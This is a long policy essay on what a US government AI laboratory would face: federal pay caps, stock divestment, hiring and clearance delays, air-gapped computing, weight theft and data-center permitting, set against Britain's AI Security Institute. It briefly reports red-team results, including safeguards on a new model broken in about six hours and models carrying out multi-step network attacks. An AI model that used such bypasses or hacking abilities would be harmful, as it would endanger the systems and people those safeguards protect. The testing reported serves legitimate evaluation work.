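### The federal pay ceiling

The General Schedule sets pay for most white-collar federal employees. It has 15 grades, which reflect the difficulty of the job, and ten steps in each grade, which mostly reward length of service. An employee with satisfactory reviews normally takes 18 years to climb from the first step to the tenth. The government adds a percentage in expensive cities but caps the total, at $195,200 in 2025. In Washington, several of the highest steps in grade 15 therefore pay the same. NIST uses broader pay bands that give managers more choice over starting salaries, with about the same cap.

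Agencies can add bonuses to salaries. According to Salvador and colleagues, an agency can pay a bonus of up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency. It can also give smaller awards. But total pay for the year is normally capped at $250,600, the top salary on a separate scale for senior appointees. A specialist who earned $195,200 and received a 50 percent bonus would be due $292,800, which is $42,200 more than the agency could pay that year.

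A few special authorities allow higher pay. OPM can approve "critical position pay" above the normal maximum for particular jobs. The Pentagon can hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the usual hiring rules and pay them more than the regular range. Salvador and colleagues want Congress to create a similar program that would let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts. Twenty experts would make a large difference to a testing center but could not run a frontier laboratory.

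Contractor-operated laboratories avoid most of this because their scientists are not civil servants. The operator sets salaries under a government-approved pay system. A separate law limits how much of one employee's pay the government will reimburse, but that limit is more than twice the General Schedule's. A state AI project could therefore avoid the General Schedule ceiling without a new pay law by using a contractor, as Los Alamos did in 1943. The federal officials supervising the laboratory would still be subject to the ceiling, and they would need enough technical knowledge to question the people they oversaw.

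### Lab pay and the problem of stock

Salvador and colleagues report that the median software engineer at AI companies earns over $500,000 a year, based on figures that employees post on the website Levels.fyi. An engineer at the top of the General Schedule earns less than 40 percent of that. The gap is far larger for the most sought-after researchers. Meta reportedly offered packages worth as much as $1.5 billion, although very few people received sums like that.

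Much of this pay comes as stock, which can grow greatly in value, and no government can offer its employees anything similar. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023. The Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading, on November 19, 2026. That was more than 400 times its value less than four years earlier, though early holders gained less per share because the company had issued new stock in the meantime.

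Government service can also require people to give up stock they already own. A federal criminal law bars employees from working on matters that could affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. Employees can stay out of those matters, ask for a waiver or sell the investment. Staying out is hardly possible at a center that tests AI models, where a former OpenAI researcher with OpenAI shares would have to avoid the models they know best. People who leave a lab usually also forfeit unvested shares, which they would have received only by staying.

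Employees who have to sell their shares can often postpone the capital gains tax by putting the money into Treasury securities or diversified funds. But they lose any later growth in the shares, which would have been most of the value for an early Anthropic employee. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, says that stock options and similar interests can also create conflicts, and that restrictions on people who have left government could interfere with their later careers.

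Britain can also ask recruits to give up financial stakes in AI companies. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded the British institute and now chairs it, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. He told The New York Times that the choice was "expensive" but right.

These rules are well justified, because a tester with millions of dollars in one company would have a reason to pass its models and be harsh on its rivals. A state laboratory that competed with private labs would face the same problem, since its staff would know the government's plans and could hold shares in the companies those plans affected.

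### How long hiring takes

Ordinary federal hiring requires agencies to rank applicants under detailed rules. Through 2028, agencies can use "direct hire" for technical AI jobs, which lets them skip most of those steps. They can also bring in outsiders for limited periods. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow a scientist from a university or nonprofit, but not from a for-profit AI company, and share the cost of the salary. Agencies can appoint private-sector experts as consultants, but these consultants may not do the work of regular employees.

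The Institute for Law & AI found that even expedited hiring authorities routinely take three to six months. Security clearances can add months and generally exclude non-citizens. The institute was writing about emergencies, when the government might need experts within days. A long-term project could hire many people at once, so the delay would matter mainly at the beginning and whenever someone left. Still, six months is about three times the gap between Anthropic's model announcements in the spring of 2026, and good candidates may accept another offer while they wait.

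The British institute asks technical applicants for a résumé and a short statement, then gives them one or two skills tests and two to four interviews, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor visas. One senior vacancy gives a rough idea of its speed. The institute advertised for a director in early June 2026 and had two by the end of November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

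### The Tech Force and earlier hiring drives

In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced the US Tech Force, a program to place cohorts of 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. OPM recruits the fellows centrally, and managers from the private sector supervise them in teams of about 30 to 40 in most large agencies. The program received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month.

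That is 35 for every place, which suggests that many technical workers will consider a government job if they hear about it and can apply easily. But expressing interest takes little effort, and most of these jobs involve modernizing agencies' software or helping them use AI. Few applicants are likely to have trained a frontier model. Salvador and colleagues suggest that Congress spend $50 million to cover a third of the fellows' salaries, which implies an average salary of about $150,000. This is good pay for a young programmer but well below the median at an AI company.

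An earlier hiring drive shows how quickly such gains can disappear. President Joe Biden's AI Talent Surge had hired 250 AI practitioners by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 between September 2024 and September 2025. Lawfare wrote that the effort was in jeopardy by February 2025 because the Trump administration planned to dismiss 497 people at NIST. The cuts targeted probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and have fewer legal protections than longer-serving staff. A new institute consists largely of recent hires, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the American one as "gutted".

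The center was recruiting again a year later, in March 2026, when it invited AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*).

Two proposals would let people serve without leaving the private sector. Salvador and colleagues want a Tech Force Reserve whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year, and the Institute for Law & AI favors a reserve corps of experts who already have clearances. Either might help an agency in a crisis. But a project to train a frontier model needs people who work on the same systems every day for months, and a part-time researcher employed by a competitor would create a security problem and a conflict of interest.

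### What Britain did differently

The British institute has had the prime minister's backing from the start, first under Sunak, a Conservative, and then under Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham of the Labour Party. Jade Leung, who had run OpenAI's governance team, was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. A researcher who found something alarming could therefore expect the prime minister to hear about it.

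Pay at the British institute was exceptional by British standards, though not by American ones. The institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the civil-service base salary. In June it advertised for a new director at £100,000 to £162,500, so a senior engineer on £145,000 could earn more than a director at the bottom of that range. Government departments rarely allow this, because they set pay by rank.

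The British institute also hired well-known people early, and they could then attract others. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist until 2026, had led teams at AI companies. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard, leads a team that attacks models to find their weaknesses. He took that job instead of one in San Francisco, so the United States lost a recruit to the British government, which pays its technical staff no more than American agencies can.

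These advantages came at the same time as a much larger budget, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Pay flexibility was probably necessary, since standard British civil-service salaries are far lower. But American agencies could already match the British maximum salary and had much less success in hiring, which suggests that funding for posts and steady political support mattered more.

### Three leaders in four months

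In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the American center, but he was out within days. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the administration had ousted Burns four days into the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through the paperwork when the department picked someone else. The Washington Post attributed the change to the White House realizing that Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

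The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that the administration had also planned to move three senior officials to the White House.

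Burns's case is a warning for a state AI project in particular, because such a project would have to hire most of its senior staff from a few companies. The government was in open conflict with Anthropic for part of 2026. If officials hold lab experience against candidates, they rule out many of the people who know how to build frontier models. Those who remain eligible may hesitate to give up stock for a job that could end in a week.

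The British institute also had departures. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ollie Ilott, a former director of the institute, was chosen in August to lead a new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office. Leung gave up both full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving also left the post of chief scientist.

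But the new directors already knew the institution. De Zoete had led the work to set it up as Sunak's AI adviser, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, and Burnikell had worked there since the 2023 taskforce. The New York Times reports that some people call a job at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests a limited stay. An institute can cope with short stays if its work comes in short projects and experienced people stay to train newcomers. Short stays would be harder to manage in a laboratory where a few engineers understood the training system and one resignation could delay the next model.

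### What the British institute has produced

The British institute tests models quickly enough for its results to be useful. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the institute was the only non-American government body with access, and it published its findings six days later. Davies's team broke through the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours. Researchers abroad use Inspect, the institute's free software for running such tests.

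Much of the AI Security Institute's testing concerns hacking. In the spring of 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours, The New York Times reported. It also found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two were GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

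In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to their assessment, as quoted by Khanna. The British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders can judge only part of its output.

The British institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on the companies' goodwill to see closed models before release. The labs also do not tell its researchers how they train their best systems. In September 2026 the White House asked American labs to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Good staff could not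 solve this problem because it was political.

### Whether mission can make up for pay

Testing a model takes far fewer people than building one, because testers receive a finished system and can concentrate on a few dangerous abilities. Developers also need specialists to collect data, keep thousands of chips running, design training methods and turn the result into a usable product. Frontier companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security alone, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A state laboratory that needed 2,000 technical staff would have to hire about 20 times as many as the British institute has gathered in three years.

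The US government could afford to pay these staff properly. Salaries for 2,000 people would total about $390 million a year at the General Schedule ceiling and $1 billion at $500,000 each. The extra $610 million is small compared with what a leading lab spends on computers. The pay gap is therefore mainly a legal and political problem, and a contractor-operated laboratory would solve much of it, though it would not match the stock that companies offer.

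Optimists about government recruitment reply that good researchers care about more than money, and the British institute is the best evidence for this. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider it highly effective at bringing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries. This evidence is biased because the staff numbers leave out people who refused to join, but it does show that a government can find about 100 capable people on these terms.

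Hiring 2,000 people on lower pay would be harder, since the first to accept are presumably those who care most about the mission or need the money least. The mission would also change. Someone who thinks AI companies are moving too fast may take a large pay cut to test their models but might refuse to join a government race to build a more powerful one. A state laboratory would attract other people, such as those who want their country to stay ahead of China, but no comparable institution shows how many of them would accept a lower salary.

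The British institute also attracts researchers by offering ample computing power and access to several companies' unreleased models, access that an employee of one lab would not have. Companies would have little reason to show unreleased models to a government laboratory that competed with them, so it would have to attract researchers with its own computers. If it bought those computers through ordinary competitive procurement, it might be recruiting for more than a year before they were delivered.

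## Clearances, secrecy and isolated computers when AI models enter classified networks

After a government laboratory has hired researchers and bought computers, it might still have to wait before the researchers can use them. Staff on a classified project need security clearances, and the computers need separate approval. The computers may also have to be on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or less secure networks.

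No developer is known to have trained a frontier model under these conditions, so the delay has to be estimated indirectly. One way is to measure how long finished commercial models take to reach government users. These times probably understate the delay in training a model, because installing a model is much easier than building one.

### Models on classified networks

OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on March 14, 2023. About 13 and a half months later, on May 2, 2024, Microsoft had a version running on an air-gapped cloud for top-secret work, according to *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024). Microsoft had worked on the system for 18 months, so it must have started before GPT-4 was public. It overhauled an existing supercomputer in Iowa, and the executive in charge said his team had not been sure at first how to do it.

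Intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit the service. It received formal approval on January 16, 2025, eight and a half months after it went live, according to Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025). By then it included GPT-4o, a newer model. In early February, the Defense Department approved it for information at the Secret level, one step below Top Secret (Microsoft, 2025).

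Later models reached classified networks much faster. Microsoft (2025) offered GPT-5.2 to commercial customers on December 11, 2025. Five weeks later the model was in the Secret and Top Secret clouds, according to Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026).

Los Alamos installed an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer, Venado. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply "o1 or another o-series model", a model that reasons step by step before answering (OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*). OpenAI released o3 publicly on April 16. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), OpenAI staff and armed guards brought o3's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases that May.

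Scientists first used the model for many kinds of research. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 on a classified network by August 28, a little over four months after o3's public release and seven months after the agreement. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-5, three weeks earlier.

The laboratory had always planned to move Venado to the secure network, but Vox reports that the move cut off some ongoing research projects. That was a large part of why the laboratory ordered two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. A frontier laboratory that wanted to do both open and classified research could face the same choice with far more expensive machines.

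### Models on unclassified systems

Most civilian agencies buy cloud services that have passed FedRAMP, a federal program that reviews a service's security so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise passed at the program's "moderate" level in April 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, federal customers could use it the next day, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). The new models did not need separate approval because the existing approval covered the whole service.

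The same models took two months to reach Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for public agencies, where they became available on September 9 (Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026)).

The Pentagon was even slower to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI portal for three million military and civilian staff. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI announced the addition of ChatGPT on February 9 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In mid-June, Kelley and Konkel's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026) reported that ChatGPT was expected in early July.

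ChatGPT went live on August 31, about eight weeks late. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the launch followed months of security testing. ChatGPT had to meet Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest standard for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

| Model or service | Government system | Public release | Government availability | Lag |
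|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classified** | | | | |
| GPT-4 | Microsoft's top-secret cloud | March 14, 2023 | May 2, 2024 (not yet accredited) | 13.5 months |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft's top-secret cloud | May 13, 2024 | January 16, 2025 (approved) | 8 months |
| o3 | Venado | April 16, 2025 | August 28, 2025, at the latest | 4.5 months |
| GPT-5.2 | Microsoft's secret and top-secret clouds | December 11, 2025 | January 15, 2026 | 5 weeks |
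| **Unclassified** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 | ChatGPT Enterprise | July 9, 2026 | July 10, 2026 | 1 day |
| GPT-5.6 | Azure Government | July 9, 2026 | September 9, 2026 | 2 months |
| ChatGPT | GenAI.mil | November 30, 2022 | August 31, 2026 | 45 months |

The 45-month figure for ChatGPT is misleading because the portal did not exist for the first three years. The wait of nearly seven months after OpenAI's announcement better measures the delay.

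The lags seem to depend less on classification than on whether the government already has an approved system that can accept the new model. GPT-5.2 reached a top-secret cloud faster than GPT-5.6 reached an unclassified one. Microsoft needed more than a year to build the first such system and another eight months to get it approved, but only weeks to add a later model. This suggests that security would mostly delay the start of a state laboratory's work. The comparison is limited, however, because operators install a finished commercial model once, whereas researchers change their software every day.

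### Moving classified work off Anthropic

The Pentagon had a strong reason to change models quickly in 2026. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models in mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in February and ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems.

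The Pentagon had planned to stop using Anthropic's tools by the end of August. It missed that date because Anthropic's model, Claude, was built into several systems, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026), which cites the BBC. On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90 percent of the work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, an intelligence-analysis system run by the software company Palantir, had switched months earlier. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by October 5, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

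The work continued despite the lawsuits. A district judge called the designation illegal in late August, but an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in a separate case a month later, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Replacing Claude took more than seven months, even though the Pentagon's leaders wanted the change badly and at least one rival model was already in the classified clouds. Engineers had to find each place where other software relied on Claude and make it work with a replacement, which might also take a large private company months. Security approvals were probably not the main cause of the delay.

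Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, because the leading company can change from month to month. A government that used only its own laboratory's models would run the same risk.

### Daily work on an air-gapped network

A researcher at a private lab can install a new version of an open-source software library in about a minute. On an air-gapped network, someone has to download the library on a connected computer, scan it for malicious code, get permission to transfer it, and then carry it across on a disk or send it through a one-way link. If the library depends on another one that is missing, they have to start again. The process can take anywhere from hours to weeks, depending on the site's rules. A laboratory can shorten the wait by regularly copying whole public software collections, but it then has more code to check.

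Training text is easier to import. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few disks. Some newer training methods are harder to use on an isolated network, because the model practices on live websites or learns from people who grade its answers. A laboratory would have to build copies of the websites inside the network and find graders with security clearances, or do that part of the training elsewhere.

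Moving information out of a classified network is often harder than bringing it in, because a reviewer has to check that it contains no secrets. An engineer with a strange error could not send the records to the chip supplier for help without that review.

The whole system also needs an authority to operate. Agency staff decide how much harm a breach would do, choose protections from a federal catalog, and install them. An assessor tests the protections, and a senior official reviews the remaining weaknesses and signs a statement accepting the risk. This often takes months, and a major change to the system can require a new assessment. Some agencies instead approve a team's process for making and checking changes, so that routine updates need no new signature. A training laboratory would almost certainly need an arrangement like this.

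Staff do classified work in secure rooms where they can't bring phones, smartwatches or personal laptops. If a training run fails at 3 a.m., the engineer on call has to drive in. Failures are common in large training runs. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Most came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

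Software can restart many failed runs automatically, but someone has to replace broken parts. At a classified site, that person needs a clearance or an escort. A disk that has held secrets generally cannot go back to the manufacturer, so the laboratory has to destroy it and keep plenty of spares.

Most of this matters little to people who use a finished model. The operator brings in one set of weights, which in o3's case fitted into briefcases, and may go months without changing them. GPT-4 in the top-secret cloud was deliberately static, able to read users' files but not learn from them, so secrets could not leak into the model. A single failed chip can halt a large training run, but a few failed chips only slightly slow the service for users of a finished model.

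Waiting for software transfers, outside technical help and hardware repairs would therefore slow training research much more than the use of trained models. Obtaining authority to operate delays both, but that delay recurs only if the system keeps changing. Delays affect small experiments most because they add a larger share to the total time. If each experiment normally takes two days and a file transfer adds another, a researcher completes a third fewer experiments. The same one-day delay would hardly affect a three-month training run.

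Restricted systems can also keep staff from using AI tools. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, this official could not build AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, or connect a model to other software.

This estimate comes from one anonymous person and concerns an unclassified portal. A state laboratory could give its staff much better tools by running a strong model and coding agents inside its own network. But while it was behind the private labs, it would depend on them for the strongest model, and they might hesitate to give their weights to a competitor.

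### Clearances and citizenship

To get a clearance, an employee needs a government sponsor and must list past homes, jobs, foreign contacts and other personal details. Investigators check records and interview people who know the applicant before officials decide whether to grant access. The Energy Department's own clearances, L and Q, correspond roughly to Secret and Top Secret.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency handles most federal background investigations. It reported average waits in 2024 and 2025 of about four to five months for Secret clearances and eight months for Top Secret. The agency has been reducing a backlog, so the waits may now be shorter. A 2004 law set a goal of 60 days for most cases. Some intelligence work also requires a polygraph or a separate approval, which can add time. Agencies can grant interim clearances within weeks if the early checks find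 no problems, but these don't cover the most sensitive programs.

Only US citizens can normally hold a clearance. The main exception is that an agency can give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a particular project. Investigators must be able to check the person's last ten years, and the access cannot include secrets that the United States would not share with that person's home country. For contractors' staff, it also cannot go above the Secret level. Allied governments can vouch for their own citizens under security agreements, as Britain did for Klaus Fuchs. These exceptions might help a laboratory hire a few British or Canadian researchers, but they would be almost no help in hiring Chinese ones.

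The citizenship rule comes mainly from a 1995 executive order, so a president could loosen it without Congress. The United States has used foreign scientists on secret work before. The physicist Enrico Fermi worked on the atomic bomb for years before he became an American citizen in 1944.

AI companies do not routinely publish their researchers' citizenship. The closest widely used figures come from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference. Among top researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 37 percent had earned their first degree in the United States, 38 percent in China, and the remaining quarter in other countries. These figures are an imperfect measure of where people were born, include university researchers, and don't show how many of the foreign-educated researchers later became citizens.

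Suppose a government wanted to move 1,000 such researchers into a top-secret laboratory. On MacroPolo's figures, 630 would have studied abroad. If half of these had become citizens, and everyone with an American degree was a citizen, 315 people would be ineligible. The number would be 504 if only a fifth had become citizens, and 126 if four-fifths had.

The 685 eligible people would then wait an average of eight months, or about 457 years of working time in total. If they could do unclassified work at half their normal output while they waited, the loss would be about 228 years. Some would also fail the investigation or refuse to apply, and citizens with close relatives in China might face longer checks.

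The delay would continue after the first year. If 15 percent of the team left annually and each replacement waited eight months for a clearance, about 10 percent of the team would lack clearances at any given time. A laboratory could avoid some of this by applying for clearances before it needed the staff. Losing non-citizens would be harder to fix, because the laboratory would have to replace up to half of an experienced team from a smaller group of people, many of whom already had better-paid jobs.

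All these numbers depend on how much of the project is secret. Officials could remove most of the delay by classifying only the work on weapons and intelligence, and training general models at a well-guarded site where non-citizens could work. This arrangement would be hard to maintain if officials decided that the weights were a national secret, because almost everyone who trains a model works with its weights or the code that produces them.

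### Theft and the value of a lead

If a laboratory's security is weak, a rival country could steal a model's weights and get the result of an enormous training run without paying for it. RAND, a policy research organization, warned in 2024 that securing the weights of fast-improving models would require large investments, beginning immediately.

Insider theft is a real danger. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of China. As a Chinese citizen, Ding would not have been eligible for an ordinary clearance. But clearances do not stop every insider, as the Fuchs case shows.

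The value of security depends on the size of the lead it protects. Suppose a project is 12 months ahead of a foreign rival, and strict security slows its progress by 20 percent. Over a year, security would shorten the lead by 2.4 months, while a theft could erase all 12. Judged only by its effect on the lead, the security is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a theft that year by more than 20 percentage points. If the lead were only six months, security would have to lower the chance by more than 40 points.

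A state laboratory that was behind private American companies would have less to protect, because a foreign spy could steal a better model from one of the companies. Strict security would then slow the laboratory down without preserving the country's lead, unless the companies' models also became hard to steal.

Private labs have already adopted some stronger security measures without isolating their networks. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its model weights. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to copy two terabytes of weights, which would give security staff a good chance of noticing. Limiting transfer speed does not protect the ideas behind a training method, since a researcher can memorize them or write them on a page. Protecting ideas would require compartmentalization, which Leo Szilard believed had delayed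 the atomic bomb.

If the threat of theft grows, private labs may adopt more of the same restrictions, by choice or because the government requires them. Suppose secrecy slowed a state laboratory's progress by 25 percent. It would then advance at 75 percent of the speed of a similar private lab without such restrictions, but at 88 percent of the speed of one slowed 15 percent by its own security.

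Companies could still choose the least burdensome measures and keep their foreign researchers, unless the government extended its citizenship rule to private labs. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, which barred access by foreign nationals, suggest that it could. Such a rule could considerably narrow the speed gap between government and private labs, but only by slowing the private labs.

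## Environmental review and permits for AI data centers on Energy Department land

A government AI laboratory would need a site with enough electricity to run its computers. Harris and Harris (2025) argue in *America's Superintelligence Project* that a national project would need a new data center with security built in from the start, and they warn that lead times for essential infrastructure run to years. Permits take up part of that time. A government builder also faces a federal environmental law that a private builder can sometimes avoid.

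### What triggers a federal review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies to "major federal actions", and an agency must finish its review before it decides on one. Leasing out federal land, paying for construction and granting a permit can all count. A company that builds on its own land with its own money may need no federal decision, and then it faces only state and local rules. But if it has to fill federally protected wetlands or streams, it needs approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, which is a federal action subject to NEPA.

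The lightest form of review is a categorical exclusion, which covers types of action that an agency has found normally do little harm, such as renovating an office. Agencies handle roughly 95 percent of their actions this way, often within days or weeks. If no exclusion fits, the agency can write an environmental assessment, a shorter study of whether the project's effects would be significant. If the effects would be significant, the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement, which compares the project with alternatives and goes through public comment.

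Since 2023 the law has set deadlines of one year for an assessment and two years for an impact statement, though agencies can extend them. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years and a median of 3.5 years. The median had fallen to 2.2 years by 2024.

Under NEPA, an agency can approve a project that damages the environment once it has studied the damage, so opponents usually sue over whether the study was good enough. They normally have six years to sue. If they win, a judge can order a new study and sometimes halt construction. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors faster permitting, examined appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024). Agencies won about 80 percent of them, but the cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the disputed decision. Most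 projects never reach an appeals court, and many builders keep working during a lawsuit, so few projects lose that much time. The threat of a lawsuit still gives agencies a reason to write longer studies.

Federal land has a clear advantage for builders because county zoning generally does not bind the federal government. The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank, recommended federal land for large AI data centers partly because local control there is limited. The Trump administration hopes that using federal land will help "overcome growing local opposition", according to a press report quoted in SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026).

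### The Energy Department's sites

In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites that might hold AI data centers and asked companies for ideas. It hoped the first centers would be running by the end of 2027. In July it chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It expected it could select private partners by the end of the year, according to its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025). Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio, joined the program in March 2026 and soon became its largest project.

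| Site | Developer | Planned size | Latest known position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | SB Energy | 8 gigawatts | Some land cleared, no foundations (November) |
| Paducah | Brookfield | 1.8 gigawatts | Power contract awaiting state approval (July) |
| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Lease under negotiation (July) |
| Oak Ridge | None | Two parcels, 245 acres | Proposals turned down for now (August) |
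| Idaho | None announced by the 2025 target date | About 44,000 acres on offer | No project in the AP's July account |

The government would lease out the land for these projects but would not run any of them. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* specifies, for example, that the applicants at Idaho would pay for everything.

The department missed its target for choosing partners at Paducah and Savannah River by almost seven months. It asked for offers at Paducah in November 2025 and named Brookfield on July 29, 2026, with construction due to finish in 2031 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, picked Amentum for Savannah River on July 20.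 NNSA (2026) stressed that it had only chosen a company to negotiate with, and that the project still needed permits, security evaluations and other federal approvals.

The department planned to make its Idaho selections by December 19, 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste & Materials Monitor Vol. 18 No. 34*. In July 2026, the Associated Press described projects at Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River, but none in Idaho, in *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (ABC News, 2026). At Oak Ridge, companies submitted proposals by the December 2025 deadline, but the department turned them down to concentrate on its leases in Ohio and Kentucky, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. Choosing tenants and negotiating leases therefore caused much of the early delay. The developers at Paducah and Savannah River probably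 still have to do most of their permit work.

### Portsmouth moves next door

The Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (April 2026) described a data center on leased federal land. According to Salley's *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (2026), SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has since told investors that it expects to put a substantial majority of the buildings on private land. SB Energy's *FAST 41 Initiation Notice* places the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land beside the federal site and requests no permitting help from the Energy Department. SB Energy may have chosen private land partly to avoid the department's review. Other possible reasons are that the federal land is still undergoing a nuclear cleanup and that a campus of 17 buildings needs a lot of room.

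The project still faces federal review after the move because the company needs an individual permit from the Army Corps. *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits* (Salley, 2026) reported that the campus would affect 14 streams and 18 wetlands and also needs state water permits. In June 2026 the project entered FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates agencies and publishes a timetable for their decisions. The Permitting Council (2026), which runs the program, called it the first project from the computing sector. FAST-41 also cuts the time for filing a lawsuit to two years, but the developer still needs every permit.

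SB Energy's two other data centers, both in Texas, were under construction by September, while Portsmouth was still "under development". Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026) reported that the smaller Texas site, Cosmos, had all its material permits. But the first phase of Cosmos is 50 megawatts, and Portsmouth has 8,024 megawatts under contract, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in progress is due to permits and how much to size.

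Electricity is at least as large an obstacle in Ohio. The plan depends on about 9.2 gigawatts of new gas power, which SB Energy says is "not yet financed or constructed" (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Route 23, Ohio*, an investment newsletter). State hearings on the first plant, of 1.77 gigawatts, were scheduled for December and January, and a 5-gigawatt plant was still at the pre-application stage in mid-November. The lease phases run from 2028 to 2032. Analysts quoted in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) saw more risk than promise in the gas project.

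### Memphis in 122 days

Elon Musk's company xAI announced its first Memphis data center in June 2024 and, by its own account, built it in 122 days. It put 100,000 Nvidia chips into a former Electrolux appliance factory, which already had a roof and industrial zoning. The chips needed about 150 megawatts, but the local utility could supply only about 50 at first. The company made up the difference with portable gas turbines, which it ran without air permits.

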